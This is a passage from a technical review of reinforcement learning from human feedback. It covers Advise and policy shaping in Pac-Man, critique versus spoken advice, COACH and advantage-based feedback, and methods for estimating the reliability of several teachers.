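These results count against a general rule that more tolerant teachers are better, but they don't rule out the original explanation for Pac-Man. Sahni and colleagues' agents learned while the teacher watched, so they could try the teacher's preferred route and receive praise for it. In the Pac-Man experiment, the simulated teacher could praise its preferred route only where the researchers happened to take it, and could only disapprove elsewhere.

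### What the volunteers' silence meant

The volunteers left 30% of actions unmarked on average, and Cederborg and colleagues tested whether instructions could change what this silence meant. In the table, telling people that silence meant "good" appears to have made their marks less useful. On Board 3, the agent did no better with these marks than with the simulated teacher's.

The two groups' instructions differed in when to press each key, as well as in what silence meant. People in the silence-means-good group were told to press "b" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "c" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. People in the other group were told to press "c" for reasonably good play and "b" only for a serious mistake. A slightly wasteful move might therefore get a "bad" from the first group and a "good" from the second.

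The scores in the table also seem to come from agents that ignored silence, because Cederborg and colleagues describe other interpretations of it as a separate analysis. If so, the agents discarded much of the approval from people who were told that silence meant "good". Ignoring silence would have lowered scores less when people were told it meant "bad", because they then left poorer moves unmarked and still praised the reasonable ones.

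Every volunteer first marked the videos under neutral instructions, so practice, boredom or tiredness could also have affected the later marks. These effects were probably small, because the group told that silence meant "bad" scored within three points of the neutral condition on both boards. The two later groups are easier to compare with each other because both had the same amount of practice. But each had only 13 people, and under the worst-case assumption about variation between teachers, their confidence intervals overlap on both boards. The evidence that the instructions mattered is therefore weaker than the evidence that people beat the simulated teacher.

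In the separate analysis, Cederborg and colleagues took the marks given under neutral instructions and counted each silence as a "good" or a "bad". Counting it as "good" made the agent learn faster on both boards. More surprisingly, it also worked better than counting silence as "bad" when teachers had been told that silence meant "bad".

One explanation, which Cederborg and colleagues suggest, is that people naturally stay silent when they are content, and a few sentences of instruction can't override the habit. But they also give a reason for caution. Agents trained on marks that called every action in the videos "good" did significantly better than agents trained on marks that called every action "bad", although neither set of marks came from a teacher.

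It worked because the actions in the videos were better than random ones. A random player almost always dies in this game, while the researchers sometimes won. Marking everything "good" raises the probability of each action in the video to 0.7 and leaves the alternatives at 0.5, so the agent tends to copy the researchers' play, as if the videos were demonstrations. Counting silence as "good" does the same for the unmarked 30% of actions, and would help even if people had left actions unmarked at random. Even a move that a volunteer thought mediocre could be better than an untried one.

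Researchers would need videos of mostly bad play, where copying does not help, to separate the two explanations. Cederborg and colleagues call for tests in domains with different balances of good and bad actions. The result does not justify treating silence as approval everywhere, since many of the dog trainers in Loftin and colleagues' studies stayed silent about mistakes. Cederborg and colleagues also expect the best interpretation of silence to differ between teachers. They suggest that it might mean "acceptable but not the best" from one person and "bad but not a disaster" from another, and that it might be useless from some people.

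### Critique compared with spoken advice

Every teacher marked the same recorded moves, so differences in the agents' scores had to come from the marks. With live agents, a lucky start could have given one teacher more useful actions to mark than another. But the volunteers never saw their marks take effect, so recorded videos can't show whether people raise their standards as an agent improves, or how they respond when it repeats a move they have just marked as bad.

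Krening and Feigh make a similar criticism and add that such experiments don't show what teaching the agent is like for a person. They compared a policy shaping agent, which learned from critique, with an agent that learned from spoken advice. Twenty-four people taught both agents live, and a random half started with the critique agent. The participants were between 18 and 62, and Krening deliberately recruited people without technical backgrounds, including a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran.

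The task was a simple grid game called Radiation World, in which the agent had to find an injured person and carry them to an exit while avoiding radiation. Participants stopped when the agent was doing what they wanted or when they no longer wished to continue. They then rated the experience on scales from 0 to 10.

Both agents used Bayesian Q-learning to learn from the game's score. Speech-recognition software turned what people said into text. The advice agent accepted the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". It repeated the advised move whenever it returned to the same squares, unless the person had since replaced that advice.

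People could critique the other agent in their own words, with remarks such as "That's great" or "You're wasting time". A sentiment analysis program trained on film reviews classified these remarks as positive or negative.

The advice agent did better on almost every measure. It earned more reward, took fewer steps to finish a game and needed less teaching time. If the agents were equal, a difference in reward this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a million experiments. The corresponding probability was about one in 200 for frustration and about one in 29 for how well people thought the agent performed. This last result was the weakest and would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons. People gave the two agents statistically similar numbers of instructions, so the advice agent's better results did not come from receiving more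 of them.

One piece of advice could cover several moves. In a simulation, the advice agent needed only "down" and, later, "right" to take the shortest route in every game, including the first. It needed only four instructions to take a slightly longer route that kept away from the radiation. When a simulated teacher knew the desired move in every square, a policy-shaping agent that could get critique 98% of the time learned more slowly than an advice agent that could get advice 20% of the time.

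The critique agent's poorer results may not all be due to critique. It used input differently from the advice agent, and it relied on the sentiment program as well as speech recognition, so it may have taken some praise as criticism, or the reverse. Participants also did not teach an agent that learned from the score alone, so policy shaping may still have helped, but less than advice did.

Participants' comments in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) suggest two sources of frustration. The first was the form of the feedback. One participant felt "powerless to direct future actions", especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit, and another wanted to give more complex instructions. The second was how the agent used the feedback, which one participant could not understand.

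A follow-up experiment examined the second source. Another 24 people each taught four versions of an advice agent. The standard version followed each instruction for five steps. One variant followed each instruction for only one step, another waited two seconds before starting, and a third chose at random at each step whether to follow the instruction. Feigh and Krening compare this last variant to policy shaping.

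People found all three variants more frustrating than the standard version, and the delayed variant was the most frustrating. The standard version also earned more reward than the delayed and random variants, with less teaching. All four agents took the same kind of advice, so delay and unpredictability can frustrate teachers by themselves. Some of the frustration with the critique agent therefore probably came from how Advise mixes marks into its choices, and a critique agent that responded more visibly might do better with people. Feigh and Krening left testing this for future work.

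### Later tests with people

Human tests of policy shaping remained rare, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still called for more. In one of the few, *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) asked 12 people to teach a physical robot arm to sort four cups by colour while also copying out lists of words. Participants pressed a green "Good" button or a red "Bad" one, and the researchers set C to 0.9.

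The experiment addressed the problem of telling a silent teacher from an absent one. Participants wore a red jacket, and an overhead camera checked whether they were standing at the robot's table before each action. The researchers compared three ways of deciding when a person should watch:

| When the person watched | Actions marked, out of 12 | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever they chose | 5.8 | 77 |
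| When the robot asked, at regular intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| When the robot asked, only if no action in that state had a positive net label count | 3.0 | 136 |

Asking selectively saved people time, and the researchers found no significant difference in how well the robot learned afterwards. But 12 actions were too few to show much of a difference, and all three versions started from the same earlier training. The human study also had no robot that learned without marks, so it cannot show how much the marks helped. Five of the 12 participants wanted to give richer feedback, such as a rating from 1 to 3 or a way to stop the robot before it made a mistake. Krening and Feigh's participants made similar complaints.

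A later experiment measured how often people's marks were correct, which Cederborg and colleagues had not reported. *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (2023) introduces CLEAR, a filter that uses changes in the agent's reward during learning to classify a person's marks as correct or incorrect. In a human study, only 57.5% of the marks were correct before filtering and 65% afterwards.

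If errors are independent, a mark that is right 65% of the time carries on average about four times as much evidence as one that is right 57.5% of the time, so the improvement is larger than it looks. An agent that assumed C = 0.7 would multiply the odds by 2.3 for each unfiltered "good", when only about 1.4 would be justified. In the rat-chasing task, by contrast, the volunteers' marks had been right about 92% of the time. Consistency depends heavily on the task and the people, so a value of C that suits one experiment may be badly wrong for another.

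A single value may not suit even one teacher throughout a task. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that a person who misjudges an action once is more likely to misjudge it again. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) give the example of a teacher who does not know how far a robot's joints can bend. The teacher's marks may be reliable for most movements but wrong near the joints' limits, where they could encourage the robot to attempt an unsafe or impossible position. Their method uses the total reward from each attempt to decide whether to keep, discard or reverse the marks on particular actions. It improved policy shaping in simulation, but they tested it with simulated marks and a camera-based object detector, not with people.

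## Feedback that depends on how well the agent already behaves: COACH

A person's feedback on an action can change as the agent's behavior changes, even if the person knows the task and makes no mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues tested for this by having people judge the same step after different histories of behavior. Workers on Mechanical Turk taught a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told the workers that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them an example of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

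Each worker watched three walks and marked every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats. The researchers had scripted the walks. The first two differed between groups, but the third was always the "alright" one. These are the marks for its first step:

| Dog's first two walks | Mean mark | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
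| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to praise the step, while the other two groups tended to punish it. The first group differed significantly from each of the others, but the other two did not differ significantly from each other.

TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume that a mark depends only on the state and the action. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls this a policy-independent model of feedback. In a policy-dependent model, the mark also reflects how the agent has been behaving. If people teach that way, they may praise a step at one time and punish the same step at another. Advise has to treat one of those marks as an error, even though both could accurately reflect whether the agent was improving at the time.

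Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as an agent gets better, but those teachers may have been getting tired. In this study, tiredness can't easily explain why one group praised a step that the others punished, since everyone had already marked two walks.

But not everyone responded to the dog's history in the same way. Half of the first group gave the step +24 or more, but the group's mean was only +9.8, so the other half must have averaged below zero. Some of those people may have compared the detour with the shortest route, regardless of what the dog had done before.

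### The advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's marks resemble the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. It measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its current policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all the actions in that state, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one.

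Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and these values stay fixed because the agent's behaviour in other states does not change. The advantages then depend on what the agent usually does in this state:

| Agent's current behaviour | V | Worst action (0) | Middle action (5) | Best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Always takes the middle | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
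| Always takes the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A teacher whose feedback equals the advantage gives the middle action +5 while the agent is taking the worst action, and −5 once the agent takes the best one. This produces successive approximation without the teacher changing their goal.

In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues show that the advantage reproduces two other strategies from animal training. One is to praise a good action less as the learner adopts it, as when the mark for the best action in the table falls from +10 to 0. The other is to give larger marks for larger improvements, which shows the learner what matters most.

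### How the marks cancel out in Advise

Suppose the agent usually takes the worst action but tries the middle one five times, and the teacher marks it "good" each time. Later, when the agent usually takes the best action, it takes the middle one five more times, and the teacher marks it "bad" each time. Advise subtracts the "bad" marks from the "good" ones and gets zero, the same count as for an action the teacher never marked.

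Advise would count five of the ten marks as errors, even though each one correctly reflected how the action compared with what the agent usually did. The net count loses this information because it ignores the order of the marks.

The agent might never reach the second stage, because early praise can keep it choosing the middle action, as with the rat praised for touching the chain. Once it takes the middle action every time, that action's advantage is zero and the teacher has no reason to give feedback on it.

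### From the policy gradient to COACH

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", uses each mark to adjust the agent's current policy and does not keep a running total. It adapts actor-critic methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of how good the policy's actions are. COACH replaces that estimate with feedback from a person.

The derivation starts from the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change a policy to improve it fastest. Write θ for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) for the probability of taking action a in state s, and ρ for the total discounted reward the policy can expect. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that

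∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over states and the second over the actions in each state. The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to θ, and d(s) measures how often the agent visits a state, with later visits discounted. Three steps lead from this formula to COACH:

1. The agent cannot add up every state and action, but it can use each action it takes as a sample. It samples common actions more often than rare ones, so it divides each sample by π(s, a) to compensate.
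2. Subtracting V(s) from every Q-value in a state does not change the gradient. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to zero and the subtracted amount cancels out. The advantage can therefore replace the Q-value.
3. The agent does not know the advantage, so it uses the teacher's mark, f, in its place.

The resulting update is

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

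where α is the learning rate, a small number that the designer chooses. A positive mark makes the action more likely and a negative mark makes it less likely. Silence counts as f = 0 and changes nothing, which is what the advantage requires when an action is no better or worse than usual.

Suppose the agent takes the middle action 90% of the time and the other two 5% each. It stores one number per action and uses a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its number. The average value is 5, so when the agent takes the best action, the teacher gives +5. With a learning rate of 0.1, that one mark raises the probability of the best action from 5% to 11%. In Advise, with C at 0.8, one "good" for the best action would leave the middle action, with its five earlier "good" marks, ahead by 256 to 1.

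COACH converges to a local optimum if the average mark for each action equals Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) can be any value that depends only on the state, because the update then follows the policy gradient on average. No small change would improve the resulting policy, but a very different policy may still be better.

Because v(s) can be chosen freely, the condition allows a teacher to be harsh or generous, as long as they are equally so towards every action in a state. They can also give the Q-value itself as feedback, without comparing the action to the agent's usual choice. But the differences in feedback between actions must match the differences in their Q-values.

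### Late marks and long traces

Real-time COACH is a version of COACH for agents that act faster than people can respond. It assumes that people have a fixed reaction time and applies their feedback to the decision the agent made that much earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues set the delay for their robot to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds.

Some people respond more slowly, and a mark may refer to several actions in a row. The agent therefore keeps an eligibility trace, which is a fading record of its recent decisions:

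new trace = λ × old trace + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The state and action here are those from six steps earlier. When a mark arrives, the agent multiplies the whole trace by α × f and adds the result to θ. λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight of older decisions fades. At λ = 0.95, a decision from 0.8 seconds ago gets about 40% of the weight of one from 0.2 seconds ago, so the trace covers the usual range of human delays.

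The robot kept a second trace with λ = 0.9999, which the teacher activated with a separate button worth +4. With this λ, a decision made two minutes earlier keeps about 70% of its weight, so the teacher could reward a whole sequence of behaviour with one press.

### Do people's marks meet the condition?

MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher would have to see the agent's policy to give the exact advantage. People see only its actions, so they have to estimate its usual behaviour from them.

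People can judge an agent's current ability fairly well in a small task. In the two experiments where people taught one improving dog over several days, Ho and colleagues also asked them to rate its ability after each day. These ratings followed the dog's true ability closely, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Ratings of how much it had improved since the previous day were less accurate, at 0.44 and 0.49. But these were overall ratings on a board of nine tiles, and to give feedback that matches the advantage, a teacher must know what the agent usually does in each state.

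The same experiments are evidence against the idea that people base their feedback on the advantage alone. Once the dog always takes the correct step, the advantage of that step is zero, but after seven perfect days in a row, people still gave the correct steps before the goal an average of roughly +0.4, on a scale where +1 meant a few treats. Their praise had fallen by about half since the start, so it did depend partly on the dog's progress.

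The 2017 results do not match the advantage exactly either. In the group whose dog had been "alright" all along, the step was no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was about zero, but people gave it −18.3. The group whose dog had been good should have given the step its lowest marks, but they punished it slightly less than the "alright" group did, though not significantly. People may have been annoyed that the "alright" dog had ignored two rounds of correction. A simpler explanation is that they marked partly by improvement and partly by whether the step was right.

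COACH could still converge with a teacher like this. If people had been about 18 points too harsh on every action, v(s) would account for the difference. But MacGlashan and colleagues compared marks for only one action, so the experiment cannot show whether people marked the differences between actions correctly.

Another problem is that a plain "good" or "bad" gives the direction of the advantage but not its size. In a single state where the teacher always gets the direction right, this mainly affects how fast the agent learns, but it can do more harm when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a shortcut is 1 point better than usual nine times in ten and 100 points worse the other time. Its average advantage is −9.1, but a teacher who reacts to each outcome will give it nine "good" marks for every "bad", and COACH will make the shortcut more likely. Buttons worth more than one point help only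 if the teacher uses them in proportion to how much better or worse each outcome is.

The size of the feedback also matters when the same parameters in θ affect behavior in several states. An adjustment that improves behavior in one state may worsen it in another, and the agent cannot tell from feedback of equal size which state matters more.

### A simulated comparison of three kinds of feedback

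The published version of the 2017 paper adds a test with simulated teachers, which the earlier version did not have. The agent had to cross an eight-by-five grid to a goal worth 5 points, going round a row of tiles that cost 1 point each. MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard method for maximising total reward, under three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER (simplified) | COACH |
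|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own score | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Marks for correct actions, whatever the agent's policy | Failed, because it collected marks in loops | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| The exact advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

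They ran each combination 99 times. COACH was the only method that did reasonably well with all three, though it needed a trace to learn from the score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depends critically on whether the feedback is the kind the algorithm assumes.

The test behind the 29% figure used a simplified version of TAMER that only added each mark, multiplied by the learning rate, to a running total. TAMER itself compares each mark with its prediction and corrects the error, as the earlier section on it explained. The simplified version is more like the net count in Advise, so its failures are better evidence against adding up policy-dependent marks than against TAMER.

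Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later simulated a version of TAMER that does correct its predictions. On a ten-by-ten grid, it also had difficulty with advantage feedback, though they ran each agent only ten times. They argue that TAMER should in principle be able to follow this feedback if it learns fast enough to keep up with the changes.

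Shah and colleagues also found that the original COACH update weights every step in an attempt equally, while the policy gradient gives less weight to later steps. If the teacher's feedback is reward, COACH therefore values future rewards as much as immediate ones. In their example, going left eventually earns about 14 points, and going right earns about 10 almost at once. An agent with a discount factor below 0.6 should go right, but COACH goes left. Their variant, E-COACH, adds the missing discount, and they proved that it converges with reward, right-or-wrong or advantage feedback.

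Their proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that an agent can keep earning marks forever by acting correctly, so it does not cover tasks that end at the goal. E-COACH uses a trace that never fades, so it learns to maximise the discounted total of all future marks. In the three-step corridor, with 1 for each correct step, 0 for each wrong one and a discount factor of 0.99, pacing back and forth earns about 50, compared with about 3 for finishing.

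A long trace can therefore bring back the loops that were a problem for learning like COBOT's. A long trace is harmless if the feedback equals the advantage, because the agent's future advantages average zero under its current policy. But people keep praising correct steps, so lengthening the trace to handle delayed feedback adds some risk of loops.

### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could go forwards or backwards, turn either way or stay still. The trainer, one of the co-authors, used a Nintendo Wii controller to give marks of +1, +4 or −1. The robot learned five behaviours:

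- go to a pink ball when it was far away and back off when it was near;
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far;
- follow the ball;
- go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder;
- go to the cylinder.

Each behavior took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked. For the last one, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then pressed the +4 button to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

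With TAMER, the same robot learned the first three behaviours but not the two that combined earlier lessons. It tended to forget one part while learning another. After learning what to do near the cylinder, for example, it drifted off course on the way back to the ball.

These results are qualitative. The paper reports no success rates or repeated trials, and the trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the strategies it was built for. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy, so the convergence argument does not apply to it exactly. The study shows that COACH can train a real robot quickly, but not how often it would work for other trainers.

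### How praise made TAMER abandon a correct action

MacGlashan and colleagues constructed an example to explain the forgetting. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first rewarded staying near the ball with many rapid presses, which the system added into one large feedback value. The trainer then taught the robot to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, but the robot then moved forward.

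TAMER predicts the size of the next mark, so praise that is weaker than predicted lowers its prediction. Suppose it predicts 3.1 for staying and 3.0 for moving forward, and corrects 10% of each error. If the robot stays and gets a mark of +1, the mark is 2.1 below the prediction, so the prediction for staying falls by 0.21 to 2.89. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, so the robot switches to it.

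In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action it applies to more likely, so mild praise cannot have this effect. TAMER's silence rule doesn't prevent the effect, because mild praise still counts as feedback. Under TAMER, a trainer who reduces praise gradually could therefore do more damage than one who stops altogether.

The case depends on marks of very different sizes, which arose because the system added rapid presses together. Otherwise, the predictions would usually have stayed close to +1, and one more +1 would have had little effect. The case shows that TAMER can unlearn a correct action, but the researchers set it up to produce that result and did not measure how often it happens in ordinary teaching.

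### Deep COACH and later evidence

The TurtleBot relied on hand-designed image features. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built Deep COACH, which uses a neural network to learn from raw images. They tested it in the video game Minecraft, where an agent had to find a gold block in a room or walk clockwise round the room's edge. Two of the researchers trained it with fewer than 100 marks per task, in 10 to 15 minutes.

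The original COACH sometimes favoured one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change its choice. If the agent never tries an alternative, the teacher can't praise one. Deep COACH therefore includes a term that keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so that a few marks are enough to change which action is most likely. Presumably this also makes it easier for a mistaken mark to change the agent's behaviour.

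Deep COACH always takes its most probable action, whereas the theory requires it to choose at random according to its policy. Arumugam and colleagues accepted this departure because trainers found random mixtures of actions hard to judge. But it shows the teacher even less of the policy, because the agent takes its most probable action every time, whether that action's probability is 40% or 99%.

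The agent also stores marked stretches of behaviour and learns from them repeatedly. This saves the teacher effort, but a stored mark can become outdated when feedback depends on the agent's current policy. In the earlier example, the agent could replay an old "good" for the middle action after it had learned the best one. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take the stored action, but it keeps the old mark, even though the teacher would now mark that action "bad".

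Arumugam and colleagues found that trainers gave less feedback as the agent improved, and that most of their early feedback was negative. They describe this as policy-dependent. The pattern is consistent with feedback that follows the advantage, but a teacher who only marked mistakes would produce it too, because a better agent makes fewer of them. The trainers also knew the theory, and Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users for later work.

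More recent evidence also supports the idea that people's standards shift, but it doesn't directly test whether their feedback follows the advantage. To deal with inconsistent ratings, Ji and Chen compared only ratings that the same person had given within about five seconds, when that person's standards should have changed little. They counted ratings that differed by less than 5% of the scale as ties. When the feedback was of good quality, agents that learned from these comparisons did better than agents that learned to predict the ratings. Rising expectations would explain the improvement, but so would slow changes in attention or mood. Ignoring small differences would also help by reducing the effect of random noise.

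To test whether people's feedback follows the advantage, researchers would need to collect feedback on several actions in the same state while the agent's policy changes, then compare the differences in feedback between actions with the differences in their Q-values.

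## Estimating the reliability of several teachers

One person rarely gives an agent enough good feedback, so a designer may recruit several. Some will know the task better than others, and one may mix up the positive and negative feedback buttons. Advise accepts only one teacher and requires C, that teacher's consistency, to be set in advance. Yamagata and colleagues remove both limits. Their agent estimates a separate C for each teacher during training by comparing the teacher's feedback with what the agent has learned from the environment reward.

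### One update of the estimate

If the agent knew which actions were correct, it could count how often each teacher was right. It doesn't, so it uses expectation maximisation, the method I-SABL uses to interpret silence. For one teacher and one action in one state, the agent does the following:

1. It sets C to 0.5, the value at which marks carry no information.
2. It calculates p, the probability that the action is correct. To do this, it combines the policy it has learned from the environment reward with the teacher's marks, interpreted using the current C.
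3. It calculates a new C from p and the teacher's g "good" and b "bad" marks on the action:

   C = (p × g + (1 − p) × b) / (g + b)

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.

The formula in step 3 averages two possibilities. If the action is correct, the "good" marks were right, and if it is incorrect, the "bad" marks were right.

Suppose that in the Pac-Man state where left wins the game, a teacher has marked left "good" four times and "bad" once and hasn't marked the other moves. The agent gives left a probability of 0.7 from the score alone. The marks have no effect in the first round, so p is 0.7 and C becomes (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / 5 = 0.62. At that value, the marks count in favour of left, which raises p and then C again.

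| Round | p, the probability that left is correct | New estimate of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Final | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Five marks on one move are not much evidence of how reliable a teacher is, so the agent keeps a running average over the actions it takes. If its overall estimate for the teacher was 0.60 and it moves that a tenth of the way towards 0.80, the new estimate is 0.62. The step is larger in states where the teacher has given more marks and where the agent's Q-values are further from zero. Yamagata and colleagues use the size of the Q-values as a rough measure of how much the agent has learned about a state. They acknowledge that this works only if all the Q-values start at or near zero.

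Averaging makes the estimate useful. The agent hardly needs a teacher in states it has already learned well, but it can check the teacher there and use the result to decide how far to trust the same person in states it has learned less well.

### Why a teacher who is usually wrong can help

To combine several teachers, the agent works out an Advise policy for each one, using that teacher's own C, and multiplies the policies together. The effect of a single mark then depends on who gave it:

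| Teacher's C | "Good" multiplies the odds by | "Bad" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 1/9 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 4 |

The rows for 0.8 and 0.2 contain the same numbers in the opposite order. A mark has only two values, so the agent can reverse the marks of a teacher who is wrong 80% of the time and learn as much from them as from a teacher who is right 80% of the time.

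Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, whose C values ranged evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each teacher marked an action with probability 0.2, so each action received 1.6 marks on average. Over 200 runs of 2,000 games each, the agent that estimated C earned clearly more than both an agent that assumed a C of 0.8 for every teacher and an agent with no teachers. The average estimate for each teacher converged to the true value.

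The size of the advantage makes sense if the eight values rose in steps of 0.1. If every teacher marks the correct action once, an average of 4.4 marks will be right and 3.6 wrong, so an agent that trusts all teachers equally has a net gain of less than one mark. An agent that knows each C multiplies the odds for the correct action by about 70 in a typical case. Much of that comes from the teachers at 0.2 and 0.3, whose marks would otherwise cancel those of the good teachers.

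All eight simulated teachers took their answers from the same stored policy and made their mistakes independently. Multiplying their policies requires this independence, but people can share a misconception. If eight people with an estimated C of 0.8 all believe that the dead end is a short cut, one "good" from each multiplies the odds in its favor by more than 65,000.

Other methods discard suspicious marks instead of reversing them. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), which extends COACH, filters the feedback before each update, and it learned in three test domains with up to 40% of the feedback wrong. At that error rate, C is 0.6 and most marks are still right. For a teacher with a C of 0.2, filtering out the marks would lose information that reversing them would keep.

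### How the agent tells a reliable teacher from an inverted one

Suppose a state has two moves, A and B, and exactly one is correct. A teacher marks each move ten times, calling A "good" eight times and B "bad" eight times. Either A is correct and the teacher is right 80% of the time, or B is correct and the teacher is wrong 80% of the time. The 20 marks have the same probability in both cases, 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴, so even a thousand more marks in the same pattern would not show which is true.

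When there are three or more moves and only one is correct, the marks help a little in telling a reliable teacher from an inverted one, because a reliable teacher mostly praises one move and an inverted teacher mostly praises all the others. But this clue disappears if several moves are good, or if the teacher has marked only one move.

The environment reward therefore has to determine whether the teacher is good or inverted, and in the method of Yamagata and colleagues it does so in the first round. In the worked example, the agent's policy already favoured left, with a probability of 0.7. If that probability had been 0.3, the same five marks would have produced reliability estimates of 0.38, then 0.25, and finally 0.20, and the agent would have concluded that a good teacher was inverted.

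Early in training, bad luck can cause this. Suppose the best move in some state takes Pac-Man past the ghost, and the ghost happens to catch Pac-Man the first time. With the settings Yamagata and colleagues used, one collision lowers the move's Q-value from 0 to about −25. If the agent has two other untried moves, its policy then gives the best move a probability of roughly one in 35 million. A teacher who praises that move will look inverted. The running average also gives this state extra weight because the Q-value is large, although its size reflects how much the score has changed the agent's estimates, not whether they are right.

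A few such states do little harm if the agent judges the teacher correctly in many others, as presumably happened in the simulation. However, the published estimates are averages over 200 runs, so a few failed runs would change them only slightly. If 5% of the runs had ended with an estimate of 0.1 for the best teacher instead of 0.9, the average would still have been 0.86.

In *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) used an earlier version of the method to train a wearable device to save power when recognising its wearer's activity. The two teachers were programs, one using cameras and the other infrared sensors. The estimated C of both rose during training as the agent's policy came to agree with their feedback, so a low estimate early on may mean only that the agent has not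 learned much yet.

More direct evidence that a bad start can discredit good teachers comes from work that uses comparisons instead of marks. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each person a trust value that can be positive, close to zero or negative, with a negative value reversing that person's answers. Their system learns the trust values and a model of what people want at the same time, with no environment reward to check either. They ran it 200 times for each of several simulated groups:

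| Group | Correct when the model starts at zero | Correct when it starts with large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

When its initial values are zero, the system follows the majority, right or wrong. Large random initial values bias it before it receives any feedback. It then gives more weight to people whose feedback happens to match that bias, and in most runs it treated three reliable people out of four as unreliable. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside information to determine which group is reliable, and Yamagata and colleagues use the environment reward for this purpose.

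That solution assumes that the score rewards what the teacher wants. A person who wants Pac-Man to stay well away from the ghost, even if that loses a few points, will often disapprove of moves that would raise the score. The agent will then give that person a low C and may start doing the opposite of what they ask. Yamagata and colleagues suggest that the system's operator should investigate low estimates, since the fault may lie with either the teacher or the reward, and the estimate alone is not enough to tell which. Hosseini and colleagues likewise warn that reversing a dissenting person's answers is appropriate only if everyone shares the same goal.

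When a task has no useful score, designers need another way to judge teachers. In *MTIRL*, Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) use each teacher's agreement with the group. Their system combines the teachers' "good" and "bad" marks into a verdict on each action, then raises its trust in teachers who agreed with the verdict and lowers it in those who did not. The clearer the verdict, the more trust changes. If the verdict is 90% to 10%, the system counts its confidence as 0.8 and has a 20% chance of asking about that action again the next time it comes up. In a simulation with 50 teachers and 1,000 yes-or-no questions, this method was more accurate than a majority vote. But Guo and colleagues have to assume that more than half of the teachers do better than chance. Another option is to check a small number of labels carefully and use them to judge the rest, as *CleanRM* (2026) does for feedback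 on language models.

### Teachers who are reliable only some of the time

A single C per teacher hides differences in accuracy between states. Suppose a teacher is right 95% of the time in four fifths of the states but misunderstands how the ghost moves, and so is right only 20% of the time in the rest. The teacher's overall C is 0.80. Near the ghost, the agent will multiply the odds by 4 for every "good" when it should divide them by 4, and mistakes do the most harm in those states. Yamagata and colleagues proposed estimating C separately for groups of states but did not build that version. It would need more marks, because each group's C would have to be estimated from the marks in that group alone.

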